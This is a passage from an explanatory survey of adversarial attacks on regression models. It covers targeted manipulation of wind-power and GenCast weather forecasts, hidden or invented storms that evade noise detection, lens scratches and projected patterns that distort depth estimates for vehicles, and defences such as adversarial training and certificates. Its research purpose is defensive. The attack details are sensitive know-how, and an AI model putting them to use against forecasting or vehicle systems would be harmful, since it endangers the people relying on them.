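The researchers chose the budget so that a real change in wind of that size would alter a turbine's output by at most 10% of its capacity. The German model's error rose by 41 percentage points, so most of the change in its output cannot have been a correct response to different wind. The farm models' error rose by 2.4 points, which a real change in wind could explain. In one example, a farm forecast closely matched the attack's target only when the budget was twenty times as large. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the altered forecast.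 Heinrich and colleagues suggest that the farm models were behaving as physics requires.

They attribute the difference to the number of inputs, since a map gives the attacker thousands of values to change and a farm forecast only a few. This agrees with the linear formula, where small effects add up over many inputs. The comparison doesn't confirm this explanation, because the two kinds of model also differ in architecture, country and task.

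The chosen outputs were four forecast shapes (rising, falling, constant and zigzag) and four ranges, each covering a quarter of installed capacity. The zigzag has no practical use to an attacker, but it tested how freely the forecast could be manipulated. The table shows the range of total scores.

| Model | Goal | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single farms | four shapes | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 |
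| Single farms | four ranges | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Germany | four shapes | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Germany | four ranges | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |

An attacker could make the ordinary German model produce a forecast of almost any shape, including the zigzag. Adversarial training with only non-targeted attacks prevented most of this, but some individual forecasts remained vulnerable to targeted attacks. Such broad protection is expected for a regressor, because an attack that cannot move the output far from the truth cannot move it to a distant target either. The training also raised ordinary error from 5.24% to 6.22%, an increase of nearly a fifth.

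On the ordinary German model, D was 0.59 for the lowest range but at most 0.18 for the other three. The higher value is more likely due to many forecasts already being below a quarter of capacity than to the model being harder to push down. The formula gives such forecasts D = 1 because the attack has no distance left to close.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, attacked networks that rate film music for eight emotional qualities, such as sadness and tension. They ran up to 1,000 sign steps with an L∞ budget of 0.001, and measured the damage by the average absolute error and by the correlation between predicted and true ratings. An attack can raise the error without changing the correlation, for example by adding one point to every predicted rating. Correlation is more relevant for a user who only wants to rank songs from saddest to happiest.

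### Inventing and hiding storms

Weather models have far more inputs than the wind forecasts above, and attackers can steer them with very little added noise. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that predicts global weather in 12-hour steps. They altered the two most recent global weather states, each containing more than five million values, to make the forecast for two days later wrong at a chosen place.

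The budget limits the noise added to each kind of measurement, such as temperature or pressure. The noise must average zero, and its size cannot exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. That error is the difference between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather, so it reflects uncertainty that is always present. The researchers set the limit below the influence of an average weather satellite.

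GenCast builds each forecast from random noise in 40 steps, which is too many to compute a gradient through. Imgrund and colleagues replaced them with two steps at randomly chosen noise levels, one from each half of the range. Using the usual one-step approximation instead cut the attack's effect to 59% for wind, 72% for temperature and 34% for rain.

They first tried to invent extreme weather at 100 populated places. These were directional attacks, which pushed one quantity as high as possible:

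| Quantity | Average increase at the full budget | Noise needed for extreme weather |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, over 12 hours | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rain, over 12 hours | 221 mm | below 0.05% |

"Extreme" here means a deviation from the seasonal average in the top 1% for that quantity. Two older attacks on similar models mostly failed to reach this level within the budget.

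The attack could also hide real disasters. It made the forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 show the storm releasing its rain over the ocean and weakening before landfall. For the European heat wave of 2006, the researchers lowered the predicted temperatures as far as they could, which produced an implausible 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. They note that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature, which is the practical advantage of a targeted attack over a directional one. For Hurricane Katrina, they lowered the predicted wind speed near New Orleans and raised it at another point, and the storm's predicted path moved there.

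These attacks look difficult to detect. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the normal amount of noise is constant and exactly known, which gives the defender an unrealistic advantage. Even so, a statistical test for extra noise caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain.

The study's attack would be harder to carry out against a real forecasting service. It changes the combined global state, while a real attacker could only change measurements before the service merges them with data from many other sources. Services also issue a new forecast at every step, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people act on it. The attack requires the model's parameters as well, though leading weather models are mostly public.

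### Distances judged from a camera

Attacks on depth estimation work in the physical world, where a norm on pixel values is often the wrong way to limit the attacker. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker to two straight scratches on a camera's lens or its protective cover. When a bright light such as a headlight hits a scratch, a streak appears near the light in the image and changes the vehicle's estimated distance.

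Each scratch has an angle and a position, so the attacker chooses four numbers in total. The same scratches must work for a whole sequence of images, because nobody can adjust them once the car is moving. The loss is the average predicted distance to the target vehicle, which the attacker minimises to make the vehicle seem closer or maximises to make it seem farther. The search needs no gradients and tried only 100 candidates per attack. The table shows how much the attacks changed three depth networks' distance estimates at night, as a share of the true distance.

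| Network | Random scratches | Aimed at "closer" | Aimed at "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The two directions can differ by a factor of four, and which one is easier depends on the network. Testing only one direction would make either MonoDepth2 or DCPI-Depth look much safer than it is.

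Scratches also had some effect on roads and vehicles that the search had not used, provided the vehicle was at a similar distance and angle. They retained between 24% and 92% of their original effect. Networks that detect whole vehicles in three dimensions were harder to fool, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

For the physical test, He and colleagues engraved the scratches on acrylic and glass covers and filmed an approaching car with a scratched and a clean camera, mounted one above the other. They had no independent measurement of the true distance, so they used the clean camera's estimate instead. The two cameras' estimates differed by about 4.7 metres in daylight and 7.0 metres at night. With the car's lights off, the average difference was between −1.6% and +0.1%, so the scratches had little effect without a bright light.

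A second camera does not necessarily help. When He and colleagues scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, it reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns such as stripes can also cause errors in stereo systems, which estimate distance by matching points between two images and can match the wrong ones. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and made part of it seem close enough to trigger braking. Ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

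In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto objects and made parts of them disappear from the estimated scene. They tested each candidate pattern with a real projector and camera, so the search accounted for the equipment's imperfections.

### Which defences have worked?

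Adversarial training has the best results so far, but mostly against the kind of attack that the model saw in training. It helped the steering networks as well as the German wind model. After Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained one steering network on their foggy images, its average deviation fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians. The test used fog from the same method, so it does not show how well the network would handle fog designed to beat the retrained version. A study by He and colleagues did test adversarially trained depth networks against scratches designed to beat them, and the new scratches got past the defence. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked deleting real parts of the scene.

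Adversarial training may also require too much computation for the largest models. Imgrund and colleagues expect this for weather forecasting, and consider checking extreme forecasts against a traditional physics-based simulation instead. That could expose a storm that an attack added to the forecast, but not one it hid, because the forecast wouldn't look extreme enough to be checked.

Some defences change what the model relies on. Hoedt and colleagues tested a network that first estimates seven properties musicians can recognise, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then predicts the emotions from those alone. It was about as robust as adversarially trained networks and took less computation to train. They also tested a network with the same structure but no training on the seven properties, to separate the effect of the properties from that of the structure. The Florida team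 changed how stereo systems handle repeated patterns instead of adding more examples of them to the training data.

### Training against the attacker's wanted value

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a regressor for the largest error in either direction, but many attackers want a more specific error. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest train station to get a higher valuation. The owner does not want a lower valuation, and an absurdly high one would arouse suspicion.

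They describe the situation as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear model, and the attacker then changes the data. If a house is really worth y, the attacker wants the model to output z = y + ν for some positive ν. Given w, the attacker solves:

$$\min_{X}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w\cdot X_i-z_i\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos\big(X_i,X_i^0\big)\ge\delta$$

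Here X⁰ᵢ is the honest description of house i and Xᵢ is the false one. The constraint uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The defender picks w to minimise the squared error on ordinary data plus the squared error on the attacker's data, both measured against the true values. If several false descriptions serve the attacker equally well, the defender assumes the attacker will use the one that increases the defender's error most. This is called a pessimistic bilevel problem, "bilevel" because one optimisation problem is inside another and "pessimistic" because the defender assumes the worst about ties.

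The solution consists of readable data, so a surveyor can see which features an attacker would falsify and by how much. Benfield and colleagues tested the method on two data sets, one of them containing wine quality scores, and say that it outperformed existing methods.

However, the similarity limit does not restrict scaling. Multiplying every feature by the same positive number leaves the cosine at 1 and multiplies a linear model's output by that number. If the model values a house at £400,000 and the owner wants £440,000, raising every feature by 10% produces exactly that value, however strict δ is. The attacker's output is then always z, and the defender's squared error on the attacker's data is always ν², so the problem as stated would reduce to ordinary regression on the honest data, at least for weights that give positive valuations. The algorithm looks for weights that fit the false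 data as if the attacker would not react to them, so its solutions can differ from those of the stated problem, and this difference may explain the reported gains. A norm budget would prevent arbitrary scaling because it limits how far each description can move.

The approach also requires the defender to guess ν. A defender who prepares for owners who want 10% more may be unprepared for one who wants 30% more. Training against the largest error avoids this guess, but it also guards against errors that no attacker wants, which may reduce accuracy.

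### Certificates for regressors

A certificate for a regressor with one output has to bound the highest and lowest outputs an attacker can reach. The search by Ruan and colleagues finds these bounds for neural networks, but it is infeasible for a wind map with 8,500 values. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifiably robust models did not yet exist for weather forecasting, and advised against large-scale use of AI weather models unless their data sources can be fully trusted.

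When a regressor is used to make a decision, limits on each output may be the wrong thing to prove. In the two-hour factory example, the schedule stays the same as long as the second price remains above the first. If the attacker can move either forecast price by up to 30 euros, the first could be anywhere from 10 to 70 euros and the second from 50 to 110. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out a reversal. But if both prices depend on the inputs in nearly the same way, an attack that raises one also raises the other.

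The gap between the prices is itself a single number, so it can have its own certificate. For a linear forecaster with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the smallest gap within the budget is:

$$f_2(x)-f_1(x)-\varepsilon\,\|w_2-w_1\|_*$$

If the last term is 10 euros, the gap cannot fall below 30 euros, and the factory's schedule is safe even though both prices may be off by 30 euros. This has the same form as the margin between two classes. With 24 hours and limits on storage, a certificate must cover every other schedule that might become cheaper, just as a classifier's certificate must cover every rival class.
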